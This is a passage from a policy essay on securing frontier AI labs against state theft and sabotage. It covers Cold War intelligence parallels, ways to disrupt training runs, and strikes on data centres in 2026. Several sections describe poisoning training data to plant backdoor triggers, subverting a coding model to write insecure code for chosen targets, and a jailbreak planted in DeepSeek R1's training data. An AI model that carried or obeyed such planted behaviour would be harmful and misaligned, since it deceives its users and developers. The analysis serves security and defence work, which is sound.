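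Distillation could reduce this handicap. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* describes a "take and transfer" approach that could let Chinese developers get around American chip controls and build on billions of dollars of American research. The resulting models might offer comparable capabilities at much lower prices. If so, chips would limit a thief less than the scenario assumes, and the original developer might lose more business than Banerjee expects. But a developer could offer customers a cheaper model and still lack the computing power to run hundreds of thousands of automated researchers.

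The thief also needs to know how to build the next model. The weights help little with that unless the lab trained the stolen model on internal documents, in which case, Banerjee notes, the thief might get trade secrets by asking the model for them. He suspects that anyone capable of stealing the weights has already taken many of the secrets. AI 2027's *Security Forecast* nevertheless rates protection for weights and for secrets on separate scales. A state can also have either without being able to use it. In the AI 2027 scenario, Russia routinely steals American methods but gains little from them because it has no serious project of its own.

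The biggest obstacle to easing a rival's fears by tolerating theft is the pace of progress once AI does the research. By August 2027 in the scenario, American systems speed up research 25-fold and Chinese systems tenfold. At the American rate, a two-month delay equals about four years of progress at the ordinary human pace. A rival that stole a state-of-the-art model in spring could feel almost as threatened in autumn as if it had stolen nothing.

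The value of a theft also depends on how far behind the rival already is. Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was only about six months behind the United States in 2025, but that estimate is old for this field. Moonshot acknowledged in its account of Kimi K3 that the gap had not closed in 2026. Neither source covers models that labs keep internal, so the gap a government fears may be wider than the one outsiders can observe.

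If AI progress continues at ordinary speeds, a lag of around six months gives little support to either side of the argument, because China could wait and develop most of what it might otherwise steal. The stakes rise if the lead starts to compound.

### When each side of the argument is right

Tolerating theft would be most likely to reduce the risk of war if AI progress were fast enough that the rival feared being shut out, but slow enough that a copy several months old was still worth having. The rival would also need enough chips to use the stolen model, and other thieves would have to stay out. The leader would have to accept the theft quietly, which would be more plausible if its own spies were also stealing Chinese models.

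Hardening is safer if a stolen model would be out of date before the rival could use it, because the theft would then anger the leader without reassuring the rival. It is also safer if the leader would probably detect the theft and retaliate, or if the rival would use what it stole to mount better attacks.

The hardest case lies between these, where a stolen copy would bring parity. A better copy reassures the rival more but also takes more from the leader, so the theft that removes the rival's motive for attack gives the leader one. Which motive is stronger depends on what each side fears. Under parity, the leader would lose a chance at dominance and return to something like the present balance of power, while a rival without the technology could end up at the leader's mercy. That difference favors the critics of hardening, provided that the leader finds parity tolerable. A leader convinced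 that its rival would use equal AI to seek dominance would expect the theft to lead to its own defeat.

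## Does spying calm a rivalry by showing how far each side has got?

A spy inside a frontier lab can steal a copy of the model, and can also learn what the model does, how it scored in tests and what the lab plans to train next. Tolerating theft was supposed to calm a rival by letting it have the copy. But a government without a copy might still be calmer if it knew how far ahead or behind it was. Debs and Monteiro's account of war, in which suspicion of hidden projects leads to attacks, gives a reason to expect this. If so, the effect of hardening depends partly on how much a rival can still find out once it can no longer steal the model.

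Learning how far a rival has got is clearly different from stealing its model weights, since a spy can know that a model writes excellent attack code without having the model. That distinction doesn't hold for research secrets, because a spy who learns exactly how a training method works has stolen the method.

### The missile gap and the 1972 treaties

In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) and launched the first two artificial satellites, and many Americans came to believe it was pulling ahead in long-range missiles. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in his 1958 Senate race and again when he ran for president, as speakers recalled at the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*. In an internal history, the CIA (1975) blamed the long dispute on "an information gap of major proportions", which photographs, intercepted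 communications and spies closed in late 1961.

In June 1961 American intelligence estimated that the Soviets had 50 to 100 ICBM launchers. A CIA memorandum for the president, which the State Department later published, shows that views within the agencies ranged from "a few" to 125. That September a new estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), cut the number to between 10 and 25. The Soviets had apparently decided to build only a few of their cumbersome first missiles and wait for a better design.

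The same estimate shows that good intelligence can still leave a state with much to fear. The head of Air Force intelligence saw the new evidence but still put the number of Soviet launchers at about 50, rising to about 250 by mid-1963. Even his colleagues expected 75 to 125 by then, so the evidence reassured them mainly about the present, whereas a state considering preventive war worries about the future. The kind of evidence also mattered. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, had reported months earlier that the missile program was going slowly, but analysts changed their official figure only after satellite photographs confirmed his report.

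In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the accompanying interim agreement on offensive missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised not to interfere with the other's "national technical means of verification" (satellites and other remote sensors) or to defeat them by deliberate concealment. Neither side had to admit inspectors or hand over blueprints. These agreements are the best precedent for letting a rival look while stopping it from copying, but they worked because they limited launchers, which satellites can count.

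### What the stronger side did with its knowledge

In the weeks when Washington learned how few missiles the Soviets had, Carl Kaysen, a White House aide, proposed planning for a limited first strike on the handful of Soviet ICBMs in case the crisis over Berlin turned violent. The existing war plan called for thousands of nuclear weapons, and Kaysen wanted an option that would kill fewer people. He finished his study on September 5, 1961 (Burr, 2001, *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration*).

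Two weeks later General Thomas Power, commander of the American bomber and missile force, told Kennedy that if general nuclear war became inevitable, the United States should strike first once it had located the key Soviet nuclear targets. Power also doubted the new low count. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs did not take up Kaysen's option, and Kennedy was more interested in ways to avoid using nuclear weapons. Still, nobody could have proposed a small disarming strike against a force they believed to be large and hidden.

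In October a senior Pentagon official, Roswell Gilpatric, said publicly that Americans could see enough behind the Iron Curtain that they didn't have to believe Soviet boasts about missiles. Soviet leaders, who had always known they were behind, now knew that the Americans knew it too, so their bluff no longer protected them. The next year Nikita Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba, partly, according to his memoirs, to even up the balance of power.

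### Operation RYAN and the 1983 war scare

The Soviet Union's position in the Cold War was closer to that of a lagging AI rival. *A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer, 1997), a study published by the CIA, reports that the KGB used a computer program in early 1981 to estimate world trends and concluded that the Soviet Union was in effect losing the Cold War. That May the KGB's chief, Yuri Andropov, told a closed meeting of officers that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. He announced a worldwide intelligence collection effort called RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear-missile attack". KGB stations in the United States, Western Europe and Japan received their first instructions in November, and their reports went into daily briefing books for the Soviet leadership.

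Andropov stated the conclusion first and then sent his officers to look for signs of it, and few of them would have helped their careers by reporting that there were none. More spying of that kind would be unlikely to reassure anybody.

The KGB also had a computer model meant to warn when Soviet relative strength had fallen so far that a preemptive attack might be justified, according to *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a later review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The model set American power at 100. Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program*, citing the review, reports that a Soviet score of 60 was supposed to be enough to prevent an American first strike, 70 gave a desirable margin, and anything below 40 meant dangerous inferiority. If the gap were widening, a government with such a system would grow more alarmed as its measurements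 became more accurate.

In November 1983, the Soviets put air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert during Able Archer, a NATO exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. How close this came to war is disputed. Some observers dismissed the scare as propaganda. Fischer thinks the Soviet fear was mostly genuine, but notes that the superpowers were not facing each other in any crisis likely to become a nuclear war.

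American intelligence misjudged the episode, even though its satellites were far better than in 1961. Photographs could show how many missiles the Soviets had, but not what their leaders feared. Two estimates in 1984 asserted that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict, and the Advisory Board found that the evidence had never supported such confidence. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) describes a 1995 contractor study that found a wider pattern of American analysts exaggerating Soviet aggressiveness and understating Soviet fear of a first strike.

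One detail in Fischer's account supports the worry that limiting what a rival can see will alarm it. The Soviets could read American naval communications, largely because of a spy, John Walker. American forces used concealment and deception to offset that ability and to evade Soviet early warning during operations near Soviet territory, and Fischer thinks these operations added to the alarm. But the operations were themselves threatening, so the case can't isolate the effect of hiding them.

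### What a rival can see of a closed lab

Even if a lab shuts intruders out of its networks completely, a rival can still photograph the data centers, which are huge and give off a lot of heat, and estimate how much power they draw. It can also track chip purchases through the supply chain, buy access to released products and test them, read the safety evaluations that developers publish, and watch which researchers a lab hires or loses.

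A rival watching from outside can't easily see a model that a lab uses only internally, how much of the lab's research its models now do by themselves, or what new algorithms it has. A frightened rival most needs to know about these, because it fears a sudden lead built by automated research. It can use the visible signs to estimate the most a project could do, and a country with few chips clearly won't soon be running a million automated researchers. But from outside, a data center serving customers can look the same as one improving its owner's next model.

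Arnold's critique of MAIM in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) centers on detection. A state has to notice a rival's bid for AI dominance before it can sabotage it, and he sees four obstacles to noticing.

First, chips, computing power and data centers are poor guides to progress. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with R1, a model that needed much less money and infrastructure than its American competitors. Better algorithms, model designs or ways of learning from data can matter as much as hardware, and satellites can detect little sign of them.

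Second, progress may come in bursts too fast for intelligence services to follow. A government that suspects a breakthrough must then decide whether to wait for better information or attack without it. If each side thinks the other might attack on suspicion alone, each has a motive to attack first.

The third obstacle is that there are many places to watch. When Arnold wrote, at least a dozen American labs were working on frontier models, some of them across several sites. He thought China had the easier job, because American labs were poorly secured and open societies are easier to spy on.

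Fourth, spying is itself provocative. A spy who can measure a rival's progress can often also steal the work behind it, and the target can't tell which the intruder came to do.

Arnold worries that American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud computing service and wrongly conclude that it is racing to build superintelligence. Arnold also worries that they might miss a powerful new design until it is too late to respond.

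Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs raise the odds of conflict, but reply that any race to superintelligence has these problems, whether or not states adopt MAIM. They also expect events to move more slowly than Arnold fears. They say most projections put months to years between the start of fully automated AI research and superintelligence, which leaves time to react. Talks about redlines, and eventually an agreed system of verification, would improve visibility.

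This defense of MAIM is incomplete, because a threat to sabotage a project at the right moment doesn't work if nobody can identify the moment, even if that difficulty is common. But both sides of the debate agree that a rival is dangerous when it can't see how far the other has got, which matters more for the question of hardening. Hendrycks and Khoja also tie the danger directly to theft. They suggest that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' development or stealing their best models. They offer no evidence for this, and losing both options would be a much greater loss for Russia than losing only the chance to copy models.

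They also argue that a state would confirm its belligerent intentions if it hardened its project while refusing demands for transparency and negotiation. The refusal might be evidence of such intentions, but hardening alone is very weak evidence, since a lab that feared only criminals would adopt many of the same defenses.

### Is the uncertain period the dangerous one?

The essays in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, disagree about where the danger lies. Sarah Kreps sees it in the long period before AGI arrives, when governments know that something important is coming but can't tell how close anyone is to it. She argues that states that can't tell defensive preparations from offensive ones assume the worst, and may decide to strike before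 they fall behind. She points to the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962, when the superpowers understood each other poorly.

She concludes, unusually, that a faster move to AGI could be safer, provided that governments can watch it happening. She has in mind published evaluations, disclosures about models and signs of how much computing power and energy a developer uses. These would let others revise their expectations without labs having to publish the models themselves. She hopes AGI itself will later help leaders foresee how an adversary might interpret a sanction or a blockade.

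Her history only partly supports the argument. By October 1962 the Americans had known for a year that they were ahead in long-range missiles, but the Cuban crisis still happened, partly because the Soviets wanted to catch up. Much remained uncertain, especially intentions, but the number of missiles was no longer the main problem.

The argument also depends on openness, which may not last. Kreps concedes that a state that opens up while its rival keeps secrets may put itself at a disadvantage, and that China might prefer secrecy. Without openness, only speed is left of her proposal, and Brundage, writing in the same collection, considers speed the danger because developers in a hurry neglect safety and security. Kreps assumes that AGI is 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicted in 2025 that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable task that can be done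 on a computer. On his schedule the ambiguous period would be short, but governments would have very little time to make sense of what they saw.

### When a clearer view makes an attack more likely

Accurate information calms a rival that has overestimated the threat and alarms one that has underestimated it. The earlier model of the rival's choice shows why. If a strike after hardening still has a 50% chance of working and means a loss of 6 for the rival, the rival attacks when it thinks the project has more than about a 13% chance of bringing a decisive advantage.

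Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the project is either routine, with a 5% chance of bringing such an advantage, or close to a breakthrough, with a 50% chance. A rival that can see inside the project attacks only if a breakthrough is close, while one that can't see inside has to act on the average chance. If it thinks there is one chance in ten that a breakthrough is close, the average is 9.5% and it never attacks, so letting it see inside would cause an attack in one case out of ten. If it thinks there are three chances in ten, the average is 18.5% and it always attacks, so letting it see inside would prevent seven attacks out of ten.

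Whether it is dangerous to hide a lab's progress from a rival depends on what the rival assumes when it can't see. Before officials take superintelligence seriously, a closed lab may attract little attention. Once they do, silence from the leading lab becomes much more worrying. The same security measures could therefore be harmless early on but dangerous later.

The missile gap is therefore a weak guide to how a lagging AI power would react. Intelligence calmed the Americans in 1961 because it showed they were ahead. It would calm a rival that is behind only by showing that the gap was smaller than the rival feared, or that the leader wasn't attempting what the rival feared most. If the gap is wide and growing, the closer parallel is the KGB in 1981, which was measuring its own country's decline.

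Better intelligence also makes a strike easier to carry out. Power wanted the Soviet targets located before any attack, and a saboteur would want to know which building houses the training run and what the run depends on. In the model, such information raises the chance that a strike works, even if it also lowers the rival's fear.

However, if a rival can see into the leader's project, the leader can show that it is holding back. If a government could stop short of fully automated research and its rival could tell that it had, the threat of attack might keep both from going further. A rival that can't see the project has no way to tell restraint from concealment, so it can't reward restraint.

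### Which security measures blind a rival

Most useful intelligence about a model takes up far less data than its weights. If a lab limited outgoing data to one megabyte per second, stealing a large model would take weeks, but a one-megabyte report on its test results could get out in a second. Many of the best defenses against copying therefore let a rival learn almost as much about a lab's progress as before, as the rough classification below suggests.

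| Measure | Effect on theft | What the rival can still learn |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on how fast data can leave | Makes copying weights slow and easy to notice | Test results, plans, anything that fits in a short file |
| Software that lets staff use weights but not copy them | Stops most insiders from taking the model | Whatever an insider can see and repeat |
| Isolated network for weights | Stops most remote theft | Sites, power, chips, products and staff gossip |
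| Isolated research sites, limits on staff travel and contact | Protects methods as well as weights | Sites, power, chips and products, but little about the research |
| Keeping models and test results unpublished | Hinders distillation, does little to protect the weights | Mostly physical signs |
| Concealing data centers and chip purchases | Adds little against hackers | Very little |

The top two measures mainly stop copying. An isolated network also stops foreign hackers from reading a lab's reports and messages if the lab moves them onto it, but a lab could put only the weights there. The next measure, isolating researchers, is harder to judge. The strongest protection of algorithms requires it, but it also removes the human contacts through which a rival might learn that a lab had begun to automate its research. There may be no way to stop the theft of algorithms without also hiding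 the lab's progress from rivals.

A lab can avoid most of the blindness in the last two rows without making its weights much easier to steal. For example, it could publish how its internal models score on tests of dangerous abilities without releasing the models or explaining how it built them. A suspicious government might not believe the scores, just as American analysts did not rely on Penkovsky at first. It would need some form of agreed inspection to have grounds for believing them.

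## Could a rival sabotage training instead of stealing the model?

A state that is six months behind in AI can close the gap by stealing the leader's model or by sabotaging its training. The critique of hardening assumes that a rival blocked from theft would turn to sabotage, but security that prevents theft may prevent sabotage too. Whether it does depends on how the sabotage works and what access it requires.

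### Ways to disrupt a training run

To train a frontier model, a lab runs tens of thousands of chips together for weeks or months while software feeds them data and adjusts the weights. A saboteur can interfere with the data, the weights, the software, the chips or the power supply. The delays below are rough judgments.

| Target | Access the attacker needs | How easily the lab would notice | Likely delay |
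|---|---|---|---|
| Public training data | None inside the lab | Hard if the effect is narrow, easy if the whole model gets worse | Usually none, weeks if the lab has to retrain |
| Private training data | An insider or a network intruder | Hard | Days to weeks |
| Weights | The ability to change model files | Usually easy | Hours to days |
| Training software | An insider, an intruder or a tampered update | Hard if the effect is small | Possibly months |
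| Chips in use | Control of the machines or the software that manages them | Hard if the faults are rare and irregular | Days to weeks |
| Equipment before delivery | A foothold at a manufacturer, shipper or supplier | Hard until it fails | Weeks to months if spares are scarce |
| Power or cooling | Building controls or the electricity grid | Immediate | Hours to days, months if equipment breaks |

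The first column lists kinds of damage, so it leaves out insiders, who are a way to gain access. An employee may be able to reach the data, the code and the machines, and also knows what the lab monitors.

Crude damage to the weights is a poor way to slow a lab. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) explain in *AI Integrity* that developers routinely save copies of a model during training and record each copy's error rate. Random changes to the weights make the error rate jump, so the lab can spot the damage and go back to the last good copy. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about an attacker replacing the whole model with a doctored one, though a lab can catch that by comparing digital fingerprints of the files.

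Corrupting data is stealthier. Much of the text used in the first stage of training comes from the public internet, where an attacker can plant material without breaking into anything. However, the attacker can't control whether the lab's filters remove it. The later stages mostly use private data, and tampering with that takes inside access, which also lets the attacker study the filters. In one experiment that Banerjee and Aarne describe, poisoned data got past an AI judge even though the researchers had told the judge exactly how the attack worked.

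They did not study sabotage through bugs and inefficiencies in the training software, but they consider it quite plausible in an intense race between the United States and China. It may be the best way to cause a long delay, because a lab can restore a damaged file but can't get back the time it spent on a faulty run. If a flaw slows training by 5% and nobody finds it for 200 days, the lab loses ten days of work. It would lose only two days to a flaw that halves the speed but that engineers find in four days.

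### Why an attack can look like an accident

Large training runs are often interrupted. Meta reported in 2024 that training its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours, mostly because of hardware problems. A saboteur who caused a few more interruptions would be hard to detect. Slower failures are even more ambiguous, since a model that learns less than its makers hoped may just be badly designed.

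Training the same model twice doesn't give identical weights, which makes it harder to check for sabotage by repeating the run and comparing the results. Banerjee and Aarne point out that auditors who can't reproduce a run may struggle to rule out foul play, and they recommend research into training methods that give the same result every time.

Malware called Fast16 exploited this kind of doubt in the 2000s. SentinelLABS's *fast16* (2026) traced its main components to 2005 and found that it slightly altered the results of high-precision calculations. According to Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, researchers at the security firm Symantec then established that it targeted simulations of nuclear explosions, probably Iran's. It made the pressure in the uranium core look too low, so engineers would think their design had failed. The physicist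 David Albright estimates that a change of 1 to 5% would have been enough and not looked odd on a graph. Checking the results on a separate system would have exposed the tampering, so Fast16 spread across the local network to make every computer give the same wrong answer.

Researchers took more than twenty years to work out publicly what Fast16 did, and it is unclear whether its victims ever found it. The public record is therefore a poor guide to whether a state has already sabotaged a frontier training run. Banerjee and Aarne cite one real attack, in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in 2025 in public code that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The text let users get around R1's safeguards, but it didn't set DeepSeek back. Banerjee and Aarne thought states were unlikely to sabotage AI models yet, because there was no urgent race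 to AGI and AI was not yet instrumental to developing weapons, but they expected that to change.

Confusion between accidents and attacks can also hurt the rival. A lab that has lost a month to an ordinary bug may suspect China, and a government already looking for sabotage may believe the lab.

### How much poisoned data it takes

Researchers had usually assumed that to corrupt a model by poisoning its training data, an attacker must control some percentage of that data, which would make large models very hard to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

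The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on a suitable amount of text, about 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained versions of the two smallest on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set and trained every combination of model size, text amount and poison count three times. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. This was meant to make the model write normally until the trigger appeared, and then produce gibberish.

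The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on all four model sizes, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. In smaller experiments, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data, both when the attack made a model switch from English to German and when it made a model answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse.

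This result doesn't show that poisoning is a low-cost way to sabotage a rival's AI, although Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* concludes that it does. By design, the attack leaves the model's ordinary abilities intact, and a model that writes nonsense only after a phrase nobody types is as useful as before. To slow the leader down, an attacker would have to make the model worse at most things, and the lab measures the model's general performance throughout training. The largest model tested was also far smaller than a frontier model. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the planted behavior survives the later training that turns a raw model into a product, and in their experiments further training on clean text slowly weakened it.

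Planted behavior is better suited to subversion, Banerjee and Aarne's term for making a model serve the attacker. For example, a coding model could write insecure software only when it recognized an American government project. Filtering the training data offers limited protection. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that if the result held for a model trained on 100 trillion tokens, an attacker facing a filter that caught 99.9% of poisoned data would need about 287 million poisoned tokens, less than a thousandth of a percent of the total.

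Subverting a model could delay a lab indirectly. A lab that found one hidden behavior would have to look for others, and it might retrain from the last version it trusted. That could take months, but the attacker would cause this delay only if the lab discovered the subversion.

### What sabotage did to Iran's nuclear program

Stuxnet is the main precedent for secretly sabotaging a rival's technology. Zero Day reports that the United States and Israel created it, and that a Dutch mole installed it at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant in 2007. Stuxnet damaged centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, while showing their operators normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) explains that an early version attacked only six of the 18 groups of centrifuges in a unit. This could have damaged many centrifuges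 without breaking enough of them to make the operators suspicious.

The best measure of the damage comes from a later version of Stuxnet. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz in late 2009 or early 2010, according to *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010). The plant had about 9,000 at the time, according to Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011). This model of centrifuge often broke anyway, so the estimate depends on more having broken than expected.

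Sources disagree about how long the damage delayed Iran. American officials claimed that it set Iran back by eighteen months to two years, according to the article *Stuxnet*. The Cato Institute quotes the political scientist Jon Lindsay, who thinks it slowed enrichment only temporarily at best. The institute also notes that Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (Barzashka, 2013) argues that the 2009 version of Stuxnet was neither very effective nor well timed, and may have benefited Iran on balance.

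The stockpile's growth doesn't prove that Stuxnet failed, because the stockpile might have grown faster without it. But Stuxnet, which took extraordinary skill and went undetected for three years, destroyed about a ninth of the centrifuges and didn't stop the program.

An AI lab would recover from similar damage more easily in one respect, since it can restore a lost file from a copy, while Iran had to build new centrifuges. But a six-month delay, which made little difference to a nuclear program that had been running for years, could wipe out an American lead in AI.

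In 2000, in Operation Merlin, the CIA used a Russian engineer to pass Iran deliberately flawed plans for a nuclear weapon component. The journalist James Risen, who revealed the operation in 2006, wrote that the engineer spotted a flaw and told the Iranians about it, so the plans may have helped them. The US government disputed his account.

Merlin suggests a further problem with letting a rival steal. A lab that expected theft could leave a doctored model where spies would find it, and the thief would have trouble checking what it had taken. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, auditors looking for a hidden goal that researchers had planted in a model found it only when they had both the weights and the training data. A thief would often have only the weights, and a government that couldn't trust its stolen copy would not feel much safer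 for having it.

### Which theft defenses also stop sabotage

A thief has to read the model's weights and get them out of the lab, whereas a saboteur has to change something and may only need to get a little data in. Defenses that restrict who can enter the lab's systems therefore work against both, but defenses that keep data from leaving stop only the thief.

| Defense | Against theft | Against sabotage |
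|---|---|---|
| Access control | Limits who can read the weights | Works if it also limits who can change the weights, data and code |
| Staff vetting | Keeps out some spies | Keeps out some saboteurs |
| Isolated networks | Stop most remote theft | Stop most remote tampering, but data and software still have to come in |
| Limits on outgoing data | Make copying slow and easy to notice | Almost no effect |
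| Supply checks | Find equipment that leaks data | Find equipment or software that someone has altered |

Limits on outgoing data can stretch the theft of a large model over weeks, but they don't apply to the 250 poisoned documents, which are incoming data and total only about two megabytes of text.

Access control is less useful against sabotage than against theft. Brundage's argument that the weights can be protected cheaply relies on almost nobody needing to handle them, but many engineers have to change training code and data daily. A lab that restricted access only to the weights would stop most thieves but few saboteurs. Banerjee and Aarne propose that a second person approve changes to datasets, and that labs keep tamper-proof logs and regularly check that files haven't changed. They admit that many such measures slow researchers down. They also note that nobody has defined security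 levels for tampering as RAND did for theft, so a lab could score well on RAND's scale even if nobody had properly examined its risk of sabotage.

Isolated networks protect better against both theft and sabotage, but not perfectly. Stuxnet and Fast16 both had to get into isolated facilities. Stuxnet needed a human agent to do this, and a rival would need one too if an American lab had an isolated network and good vetting.

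### Attacks on power and cooling

None of the defenses in the table protects the electricity supply. Help Net Security puts the direct power draw of Project Rainier, a data center in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic, at about 751 megawatts. An attacker who cut off that power would stop any training there. The lab could restart from a saved copy once the power returned, so a short outage would delay training only slightly. But damage to transformers or cooling equipment could take months to repair.

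A Chinese hacking group known as Volt Typhoon has broken into American infrastructure. Microsoft disclosed its activities in May 2023. In February 2024 CISA, the NSA and the FBI warned that it had entered the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organizations, in some cases at least five years earlier. The agencies judged that the group was preparing to disrupt this infrastructure in a major crisis or conflict, because the targets had little value for ordinary spying. The security firm Dragos later said the group had stayed inside a small Massachusetts electricity and water utility for more than 300 days. In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had indirectly acknowledged the intrusions at a private meeting the previous December, and that the Americans present took this as a warning about Taiwan. China publicly denies responsibility for the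 intrusions.

Volt Typhoon is weak evidence that hardening labs pushes rivals toward sabotage. The intrusions began when frontier labs were easy to steal from, and their apparent purpose had nothing to do with AI. But because of them, China might be able to interfere with a data center's power without breaching the lab's own security.

### When hardening would make sabotage more likely

A rival that regularly steals a lab's models has two reasons not to sabotage them. Sabotage would damage what the rival hopes to copy, and it could expose the access the rival uses for spying. Theft and sabotage need similar access, so The Cipher Brief reasonably treats them as related dangers. But a state can't easily get the full benefit of both from the same lab.

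If the lab then only limits outgoing data, the rival can still get in but can't take the model out. Its access is now more useful for sabotage than for theft, and it has less to lose if it is caught. In the earlier model of the rival's choice, hardening more than doubles the expected benefit of striking in this case. The critique is right here, and the measure that creates the danger is attractive because it is cheap and doesn't interfere with researchers' work.

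In the same model, the added incentive to strike disappears if the lab also restricts who can alter its data, code and weights, and this cuts the chance of successful sabotage by a little over half. The model's numbers are invented, but the result suggests that a lab should protect against tampering before it makes copying impossible, or at least at the same time.

A rival shut out in both ways could still poison public data, though this would probably not delay the lab much. It could also attack the power supply, but that could black out homes and hospitals along with the data center, so it would be far more likely to bring retaliation than a bug in the training software. Good security would deter some rivals by leaving them only such risky options. A rival frightened enough to act anyway would do so more openly, making it harder for either government to pretend nothing had happened.

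## What do attacks on data centers so far show?

Defenses against hackers and spies can't stop a missile, so a rival that had given up on theft and covert sabotage could still bomb the leader's data centers. Before 2026, there was almost no evidence of what would happen. According to *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, Iranian drone strikes on March 1 were the first documented case of a military deliberately targeting commercial data centers. More attacks followed in the Gulf, Iran, Ukraine and Russia.

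### Iran's strikes on Amazon

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on February 28, 2026, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American bases. On March 1, Iranian drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. A drone strike near a third site, in Bahrain, damaged it. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) reports that the attacks damaged the buildings, cut their power and in some cases set off fire-suppression systems, whose water caused more damage. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, rates it highly likely that Iran hit the UAE sites on purpose, since its other strikes in the Gulf had been fairly precise.

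AWS divides each region into availability zones, which are clusters of one or more data centers, so that customers can keep working if one zone fails. In Bahrain, one zone failed in March and a second in April, which took the whole region offline. At the end of April, Amazon expected repairs in the UAE to take several months, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). On September 15, it said it could not restore data held only in one of its three UAE zones or only in Bahrain. The Times of Israel's *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* adds that most of the Bahrain customers had moved their work elsewhere before the region went down. AWS gave no date for reopening and said it would next report on Bahrain in early 2027.

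By then Iran had attacked in Bahrain again. Its Revolutionary Guards said they struck an Amazon data center there on July 21 in response to American strikes on the construction site of the Darkhovin nuclear power plant, according to *IRGC Attacks Amazon Data Center in Bahrain in Response to US Strikes* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (Goldman, 2026) reports another stated reason, that Amazon provides cloud services for American military intelligence. Iranian state media later claimed that cruise missiles had destroyed the site. Amazon declined to comment, but satellite images showed extensive damage.

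Amazon does work for the Pentagon, but Iran may have been wrong about these sites. A US Air Force contractor told DefenseScoop that AWS keeps all classified and sensitive government operations in the United States.

### A bank, a target list and Stargate

On March 11 a missile hit a data center in Tehran belonging to Bank Sepah, which pays Iran's armed forces. The bank blamed the United States and Israel, and Iranian state media said an employee died, according to Gooya News (2026). Reuters called the target an administrative building, in a report carried by Newsmax (*Iran Threatens US-Israeli Economic, Banking Targets in Region*, 2026). The Yeshiva World relayed a report that the bank was processing military salaries at the time (*Airstrike Hits Iranian Military Bank Data Center, Potentially Disrupting Pay*). Iran's military command responded by threatening banks and economic centers linked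 to the United States and Israel.

The same day, Iran published a list of 29 offices and data centers in the region that it intended to attack. They belonged to Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and others. On March 31 it threatened 18 companies, most of them American technology firms. Truthdig's *Bombs Over Big Tech* (2026) quotes the Revolutionary Guards' justification that American technology and AI companies help choose and track assassination targets.

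In April, Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE, a $30 billion computing cluster under construction in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI is a partner in the cluster, which is the first phase of a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus. According to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, the video included a map of the site, whose location had not been public, and two people familiar with the matter confirmed the location to Reuters.

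Iran did not carry out the threat. But the UAE had begun reviewing its plans soon after the first strikes, and by September it was likely to spread the later phases of the campus across the country. The Emirati company leading the project says work is progressing as planned. This was the closest any episode in 2026 came to an attack on frontier AI, and it suggests that a state can disrupt an AI campus's construction without hitting the campus.

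Data centers in the Gulf are still at risk. In October, Iran's security chief warned that data centers and undersea cables would be targets if the fighting resumed.

### Ukraine's strikes on Yandex and Sberbank

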